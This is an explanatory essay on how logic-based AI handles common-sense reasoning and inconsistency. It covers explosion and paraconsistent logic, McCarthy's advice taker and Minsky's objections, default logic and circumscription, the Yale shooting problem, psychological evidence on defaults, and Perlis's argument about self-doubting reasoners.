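# Common-sense reasoning in computers and the toleration of inconsistency

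## Why do contradictions threaten a machine that reasons by logic?

Common-sense reasoning is the everyday thinking people use to work out, from the little they know, what is probably true and what to do about it. Someone who finds warm milk in the fridge suspects that the fridge is broken or that the last person to make tea left the milk out. In *Artificial Intelligence, Logic and Formalizing Common Sense*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1990) gives the example of a customer who may know almost nothing about a shop clerk, yet expects the clerk to take money for the goods and to object if someone walks out without paying. Other standard examples, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003), are following a story that leaves much out, working out why a device has broken down, and guessing what another person believes.

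Common-sense conclusions are fallible, and the information behind them is nearly always incomplete and often conflicting. If one member of a household remembers leaving the car keys in the hall and another remembers seeing them in the kitchen, they keep looking, and they don't begin to doubt unrelated facts, such as that Paris is in France. But a machine that reasons by standard logic can prove any statement from two that contradict each other. Logicians and AI researchers have looked for ways around this problem for well over half a century.

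### The advice taker

In 1959 McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed a program called the advice taker, which would store its knowledge as sentences in a formal language and infer from them what to do. His worked example is a trip to the airport by a traveller who is sitting at a desk at home. The program represents this starting position with two sentences, at(I, desk) and at(desk, home). It also has general rules, including one that makes "at" transitive: if x is at y and y is at z, then x is at z. From these it infers that the traveller is at home. About two dozen such steps lead to do(go(desk, car, walking)), which means "walk from the desk to the car".

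Earlier reasoning programs, which proved theorems in logic or geometry, had their problem-solving methods written into their code. McCarthy wanted a program that people could improve just by telling it things. By his definition, it would have common sense if it "automatically deduces for itself a sufficiently wide class of immediate ..." of whatever it is told and already knows. In 1990, McCarthy argued for expressing knowledge as sentences mainly because this made facts reusable. The person who supplies a fact doesn't need to understand how the program works or what it will do with the fact, and one fact can serve many purposes. The long-range goal was a general store of common-sense facts that any program could use. He called the usual alternative, in which programmers alter a program or its data directly, "education by brain surgery".

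A *knowledge base* is the set of facts and rules from which a system draws its conclusions. A statement is a *logical consequence* of the knowledge base when no possible situation makes everything in the knowledge base true and the statement false. A set of statements is *inconsistent* when its members cannot all be true together, and otherwise consistent. A *direct contradiction* is the narrower case in which the set contains both a statement and its negation. A consistent knowledge base can still be wrong. For example, it may place a cup in the dishwasher when the cup is on the table.

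McCarthy's first audience questioned his premises. In *Discussion of the Paper*, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel objected that if "at" means "in the immediate neighbourhood of", then transitivity puts everything in the neighbourhood of everything else. He allowed that a machine can occasionally reach right conclusions from false premises, but said nobody should let it do so habitually. Oliver Selfridge answered that, in his experience, people had only ever drawn conclusions from false premises. McCarthy replied that "at" stood only for the relation between a place and a part of it, and that the logic was meant to be faultless, although nobody could guarantee the premises.

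A machine can reason faultlessly from premises that may be false. If its knowledge base is consistent, a false premise affects only the conclusions that depend on it, and in principle someone can trace them. But if two premises conflict, the damage has no limit, because in classical logic any statement follows from a contradiction.

### From one contradiction to everything

Let A be any statement, and suppose that a knowledge base contains both A and its negation. Let B be any other statement whatever. Then:

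1. A (given)
2. not A (given)
3. A or B (from line 1, by adding a disjunct)
4. B (from lines 2 and 3, by disjunctive syllogism)

*Adding a disjunct* is the rule that a true statement stays true when "or" joins it to any alternative: if it is raining, then it is raining or the moon is made of cheese. *Disjunctive syllogism* is reasoning by elimination: the keys are in the hall or the kitchen, they are not in the hall, so they are in the kitchen. Together, these harmless-looking rules give *explosion*, the principle that every statement follows from a contradiction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996), William of Soissons found this argument in the twelfth century, though it is now usually named after the modern logician C. I. Lewis. No one in antiquity seems to have accepted explosion. It became orthodox only towards the end of the nineteenth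 century, when Frege, Russell and others developed the mathematical form of logic now called classical logic.

The definition of logical consequence also shows, without any derivation, that any statement B follows from A and not A. B follows from a set of premises unless some situation makes all the premises true and B false. No situation makes both A and not A true, so B follows.

Most people who see the four lines feel that something has gone wrong, and the step to examine is the one from line 3 to line 4. Line 4 uses "not A" to reject A, yet still relies on "A or B", which only A supported. This cannot happen if the premises are consistent, which is why, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic*, classical reasoning is fine for sudoku, taxes and murder mysteries.

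A *paraconsistent logic* is a logic in which explosion fails, so that a contradiction does not prove everything. Someone can use one without accepting dialetheism, the philosophical view that some contradictions are true. Removing explosion from the list of rules is not enough to make a logic paraconsistent, because explosion still follows from two ordinary rules, adding a disjunct and disjunctive syllogism. A logic that keeps the first normally has to restrict the second, and so it proves less than classical logic does. Some paraconsistent logics use four truth values instead of two.

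There is decent evidence that careful human reasoners already do something like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, in which an electron circles the nucleus without radiating energy. The theory also included Maxwell's equations, which require an orbiting electron to radiate. Classical logic allows any conclusion to be drawn from such a contradiction, including that electrons are both heavier and lighter than protons. Physicists drew many conclusions from Bohr's theory, but not that one. The case leaves open what rules they were following, but they did not accept everything classical logic allowed them to infer.

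### A household robot

Take a robot whose knowledge base holds three facts and four rules. The facts are:

- a: the cup is on the table
- b: the cup is in the dishwasher
- s: the stove is on

The rules are:

- if a then not b
- if a then k, where k is "the cup is in the kitchen"
- if b then k
- if s then h, where h is "the pan is hot"

The knowledge base is inconsistent because a, b and the first rule cannot all be true. It contains no direct contradiction, meaning a statement together with its own negation, but a single inference produces one. Any statement can then be proved in classical logic.

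The robot can prove that the pan is hot in the way one would hope. The stove is on; if the stove is on, the pan is hot; so h. It can also prove that the pan is not hot:

1. a (stored fact)
2. if a then not b (stored rule)
3. not b (from lines 1 and 2)
4. b (stored fact)
5. b or not h (from line 4, by adding a disjunct)
6. not h (from lines 3 and 5, by disjunctive syllogism)

The second proof uses no facts about the stove. It derives a claim about a pan from contradictory reports about a cup, yet in classical logic it is as valid as the first. The same method proves that the cup is not in the kitchen, although according to both reports, it is.

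The robot can still prove the two conclusions a sensible person would draw, that the pan is hot and that the cup is in the kitchen. But these conclusions are no longer useful, because the robot can prove every other statement too. It can no longer learn anything about the pan from a proof of h.

### Storing, inferring, acting

Tolerating a contradiction can mean storing conflicting statements, drawing inferences from them, or acting while the conflict is unresolved. People who argue about whether machines should be consistent often switch between these meanings, though each needs to be treated separately.

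Two conflicting entries in a file do no harm as long as no program reasons from them. Any large system will end up with some contradictions, through data-entry errors or because it draws on several sources. A programmer could check the robot's seven sentences for consistency by trying all thirty-two combinations of true and false for a, b, s, k and h. But for richer languages, with "all" and "some", no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary set of sentences is inconsistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that even a database whose keepers remove every contradiction they find should use a paraconsistent logic, in case they miss any.

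Whether explosion happens in practice depends on which of the available inferences the machine makes. Robert Kowalski, a pioneer of logic programming, found this somewhat reassuring in the mid-1980s, because programs that search for proofs are designed to save time by not deriving irrelevant consequences. They may therefore never derive an inconsistency, and if they do, they need not go on to derive nonsense from it. The robot example partly supports him. A program that works backwards from the question "is the pan hot?" finds the rule about the stove, finds that the stove is on, and stops without using any information about the cup. If the question is whether the pan is *not* hot, it finds no rule with that conclusion and stops without proving it.

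Selective search does protect the robot, but only because the prover isn't thorough. A complete classical prover with enough time will find the six-line proof. Selective search also doesn't help with questions about the cup itself, where the robot reaches both b and not b by short, relevant steps.

A robot with contradictory data also has to decide how to act. Suppose it is sent to fetch a cup that one report places on the kitchen table and another in the dishwasher. It can go to the kitchen without resolving the conflict, because both reports place the cup there, but then it must choose where to look first. The conflict gives it no reason to treat the stove as safe to touch. Even an excellent paraconsistent logic might leave the robot unable to choose, because knowing what follows from the data does not by itself determine what to do. A system with a poor logic but sensible habits might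 handle all this well.

### Minsky's objection and the logicists' answer

Marvin Minsky of MIT originally planned to design the advice taker with McCarthy, but by the 1970s he thought the whole approach was mistaken. In *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, Minsky (1974) proposed storing knowledge in "frames" instead. A frame is a data structure for a stereotyped situation, such as a child's birthday party, with slots that hold expected values until better information replaces them. He ended the memo with an attack on what he called the logistic approach.

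Much of the attack concerns size and control. Nobody, he wrote, had managed to run a logical system on a realistically large set of propositions. A system that must prove no car is coming before it crosses the road will hardly ever cross, because it can hardly ever find such a proof. He also complained that adding an axiom to a logical system can add theorems but never remove one. Suppose the robot believes that the cup is in the dishwasher, and someone tells it that the cup is not there. In classical logic, the robot keeps the old belief alongside the new one. The great merit of the advice taker was that people could improve it by telling it things, but the first correction would give it a contradiction, from which classical logic can prove any statement.

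Minsky argued that a developing intelligent system does not need to be consistent, and that consistency may not even be good for it. He thought that no person is ever completely consistent, and that what matters is how a thinker handles paradox, learns from mistakes and avoids trouble. He tells of a famous mathematician who was told that one more step would lead his proof into paradox and replied that he would not take that step. Minsky ended the memo's original typescript by saying that the preoccupation with consistency had hidden from researchers that "thinking begins first with suggestive but defective plans and images", which the thinker refines slowly if at all.

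Minsky conflates two claims here, that consistency is unavailable and that it is undesirable. The first is hard to dispute for any large body of everyday knowledge. He supports the second mostly with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which he reads as showing that enforcing consistency limits what a system can prove. That is true of formal systems strong enough for arithmetic, but an inconsistent system that keeps classical logic escapes the limit only by proving every statement, including false ones. Inconsistency therefore helps only if the system also uses a different method of inference, and the memo does not specify one. "Turning aside" describes what the mathematician did, but not how a program would identify which step to reject.

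The logicists, as defenders of the logical approach came to be known, mostly answered a different part of the charge. In *The Role of Logic in Knowledge Representation and Commonsense Reasoning*, Moore (1982) named Minsky's appendix as part of an assault that had been "tremendously detrimental" to research on common sense. He argued that whatever data structure a program uses, once someone takes a piece of it to represent that John hit Mary, that piece is true if John did and false if he didn't, and logic is the study of this relation. He also gave a puzzle about three blocks in a row. The first is green, the third is blue, and the colour of the middle one is unknown. A green block must be next to one that is not green, because if the middle block is green, it is next to the blue one, and if it isn't, the green first block is next to it. Moore knew of no AI system without an explicit basis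 in formal logic that could reason by cases like this. He blamed the failures of the 1960s on poor control over which deductions the programs made.

His observation about existing systems is out of date, since language models now solve such puzzles routinely without storing logical formulas. His claim that anything that reasons by cases is to that extent doing logic, however it was built, has held up better. But reasoning by cases helps with the blocks because information is missing, whereas the robot has too much information. It would help the robot if its knowledge base held "a or b", but the knowledge base holds both a and b.

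McCarthy held that designers need a logical account of the reasoning even if the finished program never proves a theorem, because they will not manage to implement the reasoning without one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this view controversial and notes that the products of machine learning typically bear no discernible relation to logic. Lawrence Birnbaum (1991), in *Rigor mortis*, credited the logicists with insisting on the content of what a system knows, but thought that their hope of describing knowledge independently of its use had drawn them away from that question. If McCarthy is right, explosion is a fault in the specification, because an account of good reasoning that permits every conclusion from an ordinary household mix-up cannot tell an engineer which conclusions the program should draw.

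McCarthy also saw a use for contradictions. "Ann wants to meet the mayor" may be about a particular person, or about whoever holds the office. In McCarthy's 1990 proposal, a program with no information about such ambiguities assumes that both readings hold. If this leads to a contradiction, the program has detected the ambiguity and can usually resolve it by splitting one concept into two. This works only if the program can detect the contradiction without first deriving every possible statement from it.

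Minsky's complaint that new axioms can never cancel a theorem had the most effect, though probably not the effect he wanted. McCarthy, and separately Drew McDermott and Jon Doyle, took it as a challenge, and in 1980 they published logics in which new information can cancel an old conclusion. Donald Perlis, in *Logic for a Lifetime*, agreed that traditional logic fails as a model of common sense but suspected that Minsky was wrong about why. Builders of large systems also moved some way towards Minsky's view. Cyc is a knowledge base of everyday facts and rules, and perhaps the nearest thing to the general store of knowledge that McCarthy had in mind. According to *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), almost everything in Cyc is true only by default, and its knowledge is divided into some 10,000 named contexts, including some for what a particular person or group believes.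 Cyc can typically find several proofs of an answer, and sometimes several disproofs as well, so it weighs the arguments against one another.

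## How is common-sense reasoning with exceptions modelled?

Minsky complained that a new axiom can add theorems but never remove one. Logicians call this property *monotonicity*. Inference is monotonic if every conclusion that follows from a set of statements still follows when more statements are added. McCarthy explained in *Circumscription* that classical inference is monotonic because a proof from some premises remains a proof when other premises are added.

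*Nonmonotonic reasoning* is reasoning in which new information can lead a reasoner to withdraw an earlier conclusion. In the textbook example, someone who hears that Tweety is a bird expects Tweety to fly. When they learn that Tweety is an ostrich, they drop the expectation without suspecting that anybody lied. "Birds fly" is a *default* here, a rule that holds unless there is information to the contrary.

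Writing the exceptions into a rule of classical logic fails because people can always add more. McCarthy's example is a rowboat, which people can use to cross a river if it has oars and rowlocks, if these are unbroken, if they fit each other, and so on. He called this the qualification problem. Even a complete list would not help much. *A Tutorial on Default Logics*, by Antoniou, gives the example of a rule that German football organisers might use, that a game takes place unless there is snow in the stadium. In classical logic, the organisers would have to establish that there will be no snow before they could conclude that the game will take place, so they could not schedule a match in winter. They need to assume that there will be no snow, and to give up the assumption if it snows.

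### Default logic

Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, left the language of classical logic alone and added a new kind of rule. He regarded the results of these rules as beliefs that later observations might change or overturn. A default rule has three parts:

prerequisite : justification / conclusion

If the reasoner believes the prerequisite, and nothing it believes contradicts the justification, it may add the conclusion to its beliefs. The rule about birds is

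bird(x) : flies(x) / flies(x)

or in words, "if x is a bird, and it is consistent to assume that x flies, conclude that x flies". A *default theory* consists of some facts, which the reasoner treats as certain, together with some defaults. An *extension* of the theory is a set of beliefs that a reasoner could reasonably end up with. Antoniou constructs one as follows:

1. Start with the facts and everything that follows from them in classical logic.
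2. Find an unused default whose prerequisite is in the set and whose justification the set does not contradict. Add its conclusion, and everything that now follows classically.
3. Repeat until no unused default applies.
4. Check that no later addition has contradicted the justification of a default used earlier. If none has, the set is an extension.

Suppose the facts are that Tweety is a bird, that all ostriches are birds and that no ostrich flies. The starting set contains "Tweety is a bird" and does not contain "Tweety does not fly", so the default applies and the reasoner adds "Tweety flies". No other default applies, so this is the only extension. If the facts also include that Tweety is an ostrich, "Tweety does not fly" follows from them and is therefore in the starting set. The default no longer applies, and in the only extension Tweety does not fly. The reasoner reached this different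 result by starting again from a larger set of facts, without deleting anything or holding a contradiction at any point.

In the bird rule, the justification and the conclusion are the same statement. Reiter called such defaults normal, and they never fail the check in step 4. Other defaults can fail it, as in an example from Antoniou. A man goes fishing on Sundays if he may assume that he won't wake up late, and he wakes up late on holidays if nothing prevents it. Suppose it is a Sunday in the holidays. If the reasoner applies the fishing rule first, the holiday rule then applies too and contradicts the assumption behind the fishing rule, so this attempt fails. If the reasoner applies the holiday rule first, the fishing rule can't apply, so the only extension is the one in which the man wakes up late.

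Whether a default applies depends on what the reasoner will not end up believing, which in turn depends on which defaults apply. Reiter's own definition deals with this circularity by starting from a guess at the finished set of beliefs and using that guess for every consistency check. The guess counts as an extension if applying the defaults gives back exactly the same set. Some theories have no extension, such as one whose single default assumes p and concludes "not p". But Reiter proved that if all the defaults are normal, there is always at least one.

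### Circumscription

McCarthy approached the problem through an old puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that seats two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. McCarthy imagines someone who suggests walking to a bridge half a mile upstream. When the puzzle-setter rules out bridges, the person proposes a helicopter, and when told the proper solution, objects that the boat may leak. Classical logic permits all these responses because the puzzle as stated doesn't exclude bridges, helicopters or leaks. McCarthy wanted a rule for conjecturing that the only relevant things are those the stated facts require, and he called this rule *circumscription*.

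McCarthy (1984), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, applied the rule to exceptions by means of a single predicate, "abnormal". The simplest version, from lecture slides in TU Dresden's *Introduction to Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (2017), has two statements: all birds that are not abnormal fly, and Tweety is a bird. Three kinds of situation fit them:

- Tweety is normal and flies.
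- Tweety is abnormal and flies.
- Tweety is abnormal and does not fly.

Classical logic does not yield the conclusion that Tweety flies, because in the third kind of situation Tweety does not. Circumscription keeps only the situations with as little abnormality as the facts allow. That leaves the first kind, in which Tweety flies. If the reasoner learns that Tweety is an ostrich and that ostriches are abnormal birds, these facts rule out the first kind, and it no longer follows that Tweety flies. To get the stronger conclusion that Tweety does not fly, McCarthy added a rule that ostriches can't fly unless they are abnormal in some further respect. He treated each respect separately, so a bird that is abnormal in its flying still counts as normal in its feathers.

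In symbols, let A(ab, flies) be all the stated facts joined by "and", where "ab" stands for "abnormal". Circumscribing abnormality turns them into this:

A(ab, flies) is true, and A(ab′, flies′) is false for every ab′ and flies′ where ab′ covers only some of the things that ab covers.

The first half repeats the facts, and the second half rules out any way of satisfying them with less abnormality. All inference after that is ordinary deduction, which McCarthy thought a great advantage because he wanted to avoid modifying logic if possible.

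The designer has to choose which predicates may change when minimising abnormality. "Flies" must be one of them. McCarthy noticed that if "bird", "ostrich", "penguin" and "canary" may change too, and the facts name no particular bird, his axioms lead to the conclusion that there are no birds, because a world without birds contains fewer abnormal things.

A *model* of a set of statements is a situation in which they are all true. The idea behind circumscription is to conclude whatever holds in the most normal models, even if it does not hold in all of them. Yoav Shoham later stated this idea in general form. New facts can rule out the most normal models, so that others become the most normal and the conclusions change. Default logic has a similar aim, but it applies rules instead of comparing models. Roughly, each extension describes one way for things to be as normal as the facts permit.

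What counts as "normal" can depend on something other than frequency. In McCarthy's example, a customer orders a bird cage and receives one without a top. The customer can refuse to pay, even though nobody mentioned that the bird could fly. If the bird is a penguin, the customer is expected to say so. This convention would still work, though less efficiently, in a country where most caged birds were flightless. Antoniou adds the presumption of innocence, a default that courts adopt because of the harm a wrong conviction does, whatever the proportion of guilty defendants.

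### When defaults disagree

Richard Nixon was a Quaker and a Republican. By default, Quakers are pacifists and Republicans are not. Both rules are normal defaults, and the construction above can begin with either. If the reasoner applies the Quaker rule first, it concludes that Nixon is a pacifist, which blocks the Republican rule. If it applies the Republican rule first, it concludes that he is not a pacifist, which blocks the Quaker rule. The theory therefore has two extensions. Neither contains a contradiction, because in step 2 the reasoner checks each default against everything it believes by then. A reasoner that checked defaults only against the original facts would apply both and contradict itself.

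The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a radical departure from classical logic, in which a set of axioms has a single set of consequences. Default logic can produce several sets and provides no way to choose between them. A cautious reasoner accepts only the *sceptical conclusions*, those in every extension, and so has no opinion on whether Nixon is a pacifist. A bold reasoner accepts any conclusion in at least one extension, and so accepts "Nixon is a pacifist" and "Nixon is not a pacifist" separately, but not their conjunction.

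The better policy depends on how the conclusions will be used. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001), the cautious policy suits a reasoner that is updating its beliefs, while the bold policy suits one that is surveying the defensible options before a practical choice that preferences or values will settle. Circumscription is cautious by construction. If one writes the Nixon example with abnormal Quakers and abnormal Republicans, he is a pacifist in some of the most normal models but not in others, so it follows only that he is an abnormal Quaker or an abnormal Republican.

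Cautious reasoning can still lead to conclusions that some logicians distrust. Suppose that pacifists are usually doves, non-pacifists are usually hawks, and both doves and hawks are usually active in politics. Then Nixon is politically active in every extension, but the two arguments for this rest on premises that cannot both be true. John Horty advised accepting such a conclusion when the benefit of drawing it is large compared with the harm a mistake would do, and avoiding it as that harm increases. The logic contains no information about the benefit or the harm.

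In other conflicts, one default should clearly prevail. Suppose "ostriches do not fly" is itself only a default. Plain default logic gives two extensions for Tweety the ostrich, and in one of them Tweety flies. People would prefer the rule about ostriches because it is more specific, but Reiter's original system cannot express that preference, and the versions with priorities are much more complicated. Reiter and Criscuolo (1980), in *Some Representational Issues in Default Reasoning*, found that defaults that look harmless individually can also cause problems when combined. Antoniou gives the example of Bill, who dropped out of high school. High-school dropouts are typically adults, and adults typically have jobs, so by default Bill has a job. To block this conclusion, someone has to rewrite the second default so that it applies only where one may assume that the adult is not a dropout.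 This requires listing an exception in the rule, which defaults were meant to avoid.

### The Yale shooting problem

A planning program has to work out what each action leaves unchanged. Typing the "a" in "cat", for example, does not erase the "c". Some designers write an axiom for everything that each action leaves unchanged. An alternative is to use a single default, that things stay as they are unless something changes them. In the mid-1980s, Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, at Yale, tried this default on a very short story and got the wrong ending.

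In the version in Morgenstern's *Nonmonotonic Logics*, a gun is loaded at 1:00, and someone fires it at a turkey at 3:00. The turkey is alive until then, and firing a loaded gun at a turkey kills the turkey at once. By default, guns stay loaded and turkeys stay alive. The reasoner can apply these two defaults in either order.

- It applies the default about guns first. The gun is still loaded at 3:00, so the shot kills the turkey. The facts now contradict the assumption that the turkey stays alive, and the default about turkeys is of no use at that point.
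- It applies the default about turkeys first. The turkey is alive after the shot. A loaded gun would have killed it, so the gun was not loaded at 3:00. The default about guns no longer applies, and the gun has somehow become unloaded while everyone was waiting.

Each story makes an exception to one default. Default logic does not favour the first story, so a cautious reasoner cannot conclude that the turkey is dead, and a bold one may conclude that it is alive. Circumscription has the same problem, because models in which the turkey dies are as normal as models in which it survives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a planning program built this way could not verify a reasonable plan to kill the turkey and would fail in all but the simplest cases.

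The facts here are consistent, and so is each extension. The failure comes from how the formalism counts exceptions. A person sees that the shot explains the turkey's death and that nothing explains the unloading. Later systems could represent this difference. Leora Morgenstern and Lynn Andrea Stein minimised unmotivated actions. An action can be motivated directly by an axiom or through a chain of causes.

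Andrew Baker kept circumscription and changed what it compares. His axioms guarantee that a situation exists for every combination of conditions, including one with a live turkey and a loaded gun, whether or not it occurs in the story. Shooting in that situation changes the turkey from alive to dead, so every model must include this exception. A model in which waiting unloads the gun adds an exception without avoiding this one, so it is not among the most normal, and the turkey dies as expected. Murray Shanahan developed Baker's idea further in the event calculus, a formal language for events and their effects. By then researchers had more than a dozen such stories to test their systems on, including the Stolen Car and the Walking Turkey, so a fix for one story was no longer enough.

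### When the firm facts conflict

So far every conflict has been between two defaults, or between a default and a fact. When a default conclusion contradicts a fact, the reasoner keeps the fact and drops the conclusion. When defaults conflict, the reasoner gets several extensions or several kinds of normal model. But if two facts contradict each other, every statement follows in both formalisms.

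In default logic, the household robot's two conflicting reports about a cup lead it to accept every statement. Everything the robot has stored counts as firm fact except the rule about the stove, which becomes a default: if the stove is on, and it is consistent to assume that the pan is hot, the robot concludes that the pan is hot. Step 1 of the construction takes everything that follows classically from the facts, which by explosion is every statement in the language. This includes "the pan is not hot", so the default about the pan does not apply. No other default with a justification can apply either, since the set contains the negation of every justification. The construction stops at once with nothing for step 4 to check, and the theory has exactly one extension, which contains every statement. With only one extension, a cautious robot accepts the same statements as a bold one, including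 both that the pan is hot and that it isn't.

Some logicians have tried to make default logic more tolerant of faulty input. Antoniou reports their argument that information increasingly comes from many sources, and that pieces which make sense separately may cause problems when combined. Witold Łukaszewicz devised a variant in which every default theory has an extension, even if it contains rules that undermine themselves. But the variant tolerates only faulty defaults, and if the facts are inconsistent, the extension is again the set of all statements.

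The first half of the circumscription formula given earlier is A, the facts. Circumscription only adds to A, so anything that A proves classically remains provable, and an inconsistent A proves everything. The account in terms of models gives the same result, because inconsistent facts have no models, and therefore no most normal models in which a statement could be false.

In Shoham's general theory, provided there are no endless chains of ever more normal models, premises lead to a contradiction only if they already do so in classical logic. Jumping to conclusions in this way therefore cannot introduce a contradiction into consistent facts or remove one that was already there. In *An Approach to Human-level Commonsense Reasoning*, Anderson, Gomaa and colleagues call inconsistency a disaster for logics that describe everything a reasoner will eventually be able to prove, which include these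 two.

A designer who expects errors can store the robot's two reports as defaults instead of facts. This gives two extensions, one with the cup on the table and the other with the cup in the dishwasher. The cup is in the kitchen and the pan is hot in both, so the cautious robot draws the right conclusions. Cyc largely takes this approach, treating almost everything as true only by default. But each independent pair of conflicting reports doubles the number of extensions, so twenty pairs give more than a million. The designer must also guess correctly which entries might be wrong, because a single contradiction among those stored as facts still makes every statement derivable. And Perlis proved that a default reasoner can become inconsistent without any bad data, merely by believing that some of its default conclusions are mistaken.

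### Do people treat rules as defaults?

These systems appeal largely because they resemble ordinary thinking, and some experimental evidence supports the resemblance. Anderson and colleagues describe a 1989 study in which the psychologist Ruth Byrne told people that if a woman has an essay to write, she will study late in the library, and that she has an essay to write. 96% accepted the conclusion that she will study late in the library. When Byrne gave other people the further premise that if the library stays open, the woman will study late in the library, 38% accepted the same conclusion.

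In classical logic the conclusion follows in both cases, since adding a premise can't invalidate a proof. Byrne's participants apparently assumed the first rule held only if nothing interfered, and the extra premise reminded them of something that could. Anderson and colleagues conclude that people tacitly treat many rules as defaults.

Reiter's logic does not reproduce the result as it stands, though. The natural default is that a woman with an essay to write studies late if one may assume that the library is open. The participants never learned that it was closed, so the assumption remained consistent with everything they knew, and by Reiter's definition they should have kept drawing the conclusion. To explain why fewer did, the extra sentence must have changed how they understood the rule before any default logic was applied, so that they had to know the library was open and could not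 just assume it. Byrne thought the experiments showed that psychologists need to explain how people come to interpret premises of the same apparent form in different ways.

The main rival explanation is probabilistic. It holds that people asked whether a conclusion follows actually judge how likely it is, given what they have just heard. At first it seems very likely that the woman will be in the library, but the mention of opening hours makes it seem less likely, so fewer people agree. Anderson and colleagues list several probabilistic accounts among the explanations for other reasoning tasks, including Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater's theory that human reasoning is a form of Bayesian inference, which updates probabilities in light of evidence.

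Byrne's percentages do not show whether people apply a default rule or judge probabilities, because they measure how many people accepted the conclusion, not how confident they were. Perhaps 38% ignored the hint about opening hours and the others took it as a blocking condition, or perhaps nearly everyone was moderately confident and the 38% were just confident enough to say yes. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by varying how likely the library is to close. If people are judging probabilities, acceptance should fall fairly smoothly as closure becomes more likely, whereas a plain default treats likely and remote exceptions alike.

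The two accounts may also be less opposed than they look. In *Coherence and Nonmonotonicity in Human Reasoning*, Pfeifer and Kleiter (2005) ran four experiments on three rules from System P, a standard set of principles for nonmonotonic inference. One rule allows a step from "birds normally fly" and "birds normally have feathers" to "birds normally fly and have feathers". They compared people's inferences with the upper and lower limits set by probability theory and found fairly good agreement. Because they had derived those limits from a probabilistic interpretation of System P, the agreement is evidence for the nonmonotonic rules as much as for the probabilistic account.

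McCarthy resisted the probabilistic approach from the start. He doubted that anyone could give a serious number for the chance of a bridge near three missionaries and three cannibals. He also thought that people settle on the ordinary reading of the puzzle before they have any list of possibilities to assign probabilities to. By 1984 he allowed that probabilities would be fine "if we had the numbers", and he acknowledged that circumscription cannot weigh evidence and is suited to snap decisions. The numbers turned out to be less of an obstacle for engineers than he expected. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, probabilistic methods were practical by the end of the 1980s, and in many applications clearly better than nonmonotonic logic.

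### What the logical programme achieved

The programme answered Minsky's objection with several precise systems that can withdraw a conclusion. Building these systems also revealed difficulties that would have been hard to foresee without them. For example, the assumption that "things stay as they are" leaves open whether a turkey survives a gunshot.

In *Logical Formalizations of Commonsense Reasoning*, Davis (2017), a computer scientist at New York University, surveyed attempts to express everyday knowledge in logic. He judged that the problem of representation was close to solved only for time. There was considerable work on space, physics and everyday psychology, but it had large gaps, and there was very little on biology and social institutions. One of his test passages is a newspaper-style account of the Mona Lisa's disappearance from the Louvre in 1911. A reader has to realise that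 someone stole the painting, which the passage never states, and that the curators do not know where it is. Davis wrote that nobody knew how to represent all the knowledge this takes. He described the work in his survey as mostly theoretical, and said that most successful AI applications avoided common-sense knowledge altogether.

Part of the reason is computational. Before applying a default, a program must check that the default's justification is consistent with everything else, which no general procedure can do in languages with "all" and "some". Morgenstern points out that even for simpler languages, the known methods can take exponential time. Restricted systems do much better. Prolog and other logic-programming languages, for example, treat a statement as false when the attempt to prove it fails, which is a simple and fast form of nonmonotonic reasoning. By the late 1990s people had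 used logic programming for tasks from railway control to medical diagnosis, though few of the programs relied much on nonmonotonic reasoning. Anderson and colleagues make a different criticism, that the logics define the complete and usually infinite set of conclusions a reasoner is entitled to but give little indication of which to draw first or which are worth the time, though a builder needs to know both.

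Davis thought logic lost its place in AI because of the success of machine learning from large collections of text, not because of any of these problems or the attacks by Minsky and later by McDermott. Neither critic had foreseen or welcomed that success. Language models have since strengthened his point, as they now readily answer questions like those about the Mona Lisa, and his remark that applications avoid common sense no longer describes the field.

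Logical methods are still used, but in fewer areas. In a 2024 revision, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits them with real success in robot planning and in systems of several programs that must reason about what the others know. Davis notes that solvers for logic without "all" and "some" can often handle thousands or even millions of basic statements, and that engineers use them widely to check hardware and software.

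## Can a reasoner that knows it makes mistakes be consistent?

Default logic and circumscription both need consistent facts to start from. In *On the Consistency of Commonsense Reasoning* (1986), Perlis argued that even carefully checked data would not be enough to keep a reasoner consistent. A sensible reasoner knows that its default conclusions are sometimes wrong. Perlis showed that if it also remembers which conclusions it has drawn, its beliefs cannot all be true together.

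### What counts as a belief

The argument depends on what counts as a belief, because people use the word for everything from a firm conviction to a hunch. Perlis defined a *use-belief* as a statement that an agent is willing to use as a step in reasoning when it plans what to do. A driver who walks straight to where she parked has the use-belief that her car is still there, even if she would admit that someone could have moved it. If she first checks the bus times in case the car is gone, she believes only that it is probably there.

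A use-belief doesn't always determine what the agent does. A smoker may believe that smoking is dangerous and keep smoking, because other beliefs and wishes compete with that one. The belief still affects other plans, for instance when the smoker tries to stop a twelve-year-old niece from starting.

Perlis chose this definition because conflicts between use-beliefs matter for action. Suppose someone plans to drop a cup by letting go of it, then learns that honey on the rim will make it stick to their fingers. "The cup will fall" now conflicts with "the cup will not fall", and this conflict is the reason to change the plan, perhaps by wiping off the honey. The hedged statements "the cup may fall" and "the cup may not fall" are compatible, so they give no such reason.

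### Israel's argument and the gap in it

David Israel, an early critic of nonmonotonic logic, had already argued that common-sense beliefs are usually inconsistent. According to Perlis, Israel argued in *What's Wrong with Non-Monotonic Logic?* (1980) that any rational agent will believe that some of its beliefs are false. But the agent also believes each of its beliefs to be true, so it seems to believe both that they are all true and that some are false.

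Perlis found a gap in this argument. Take an agent with exactly three beliefs: A, B, and M, where M is "at least one of my beliefs is false". To reach a contradiction, the agent must infer from M that A, B and M are not all true. It can do so only if it also believes that A, B and M are its only beliefs, but that would be a fourth belief, not one of the three. Without it, the three beliefs are consistent, because all three could be true if the agent also had some other belief that was false.

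Naming the whole set of beliefs doesn't help. The agent may call the set S and believe that something in S is false, but nothing in its reasoning tells it that S contains exactly A, B and M. It therefore cannot use its general belief that it makes mistakes to deny anything specific.

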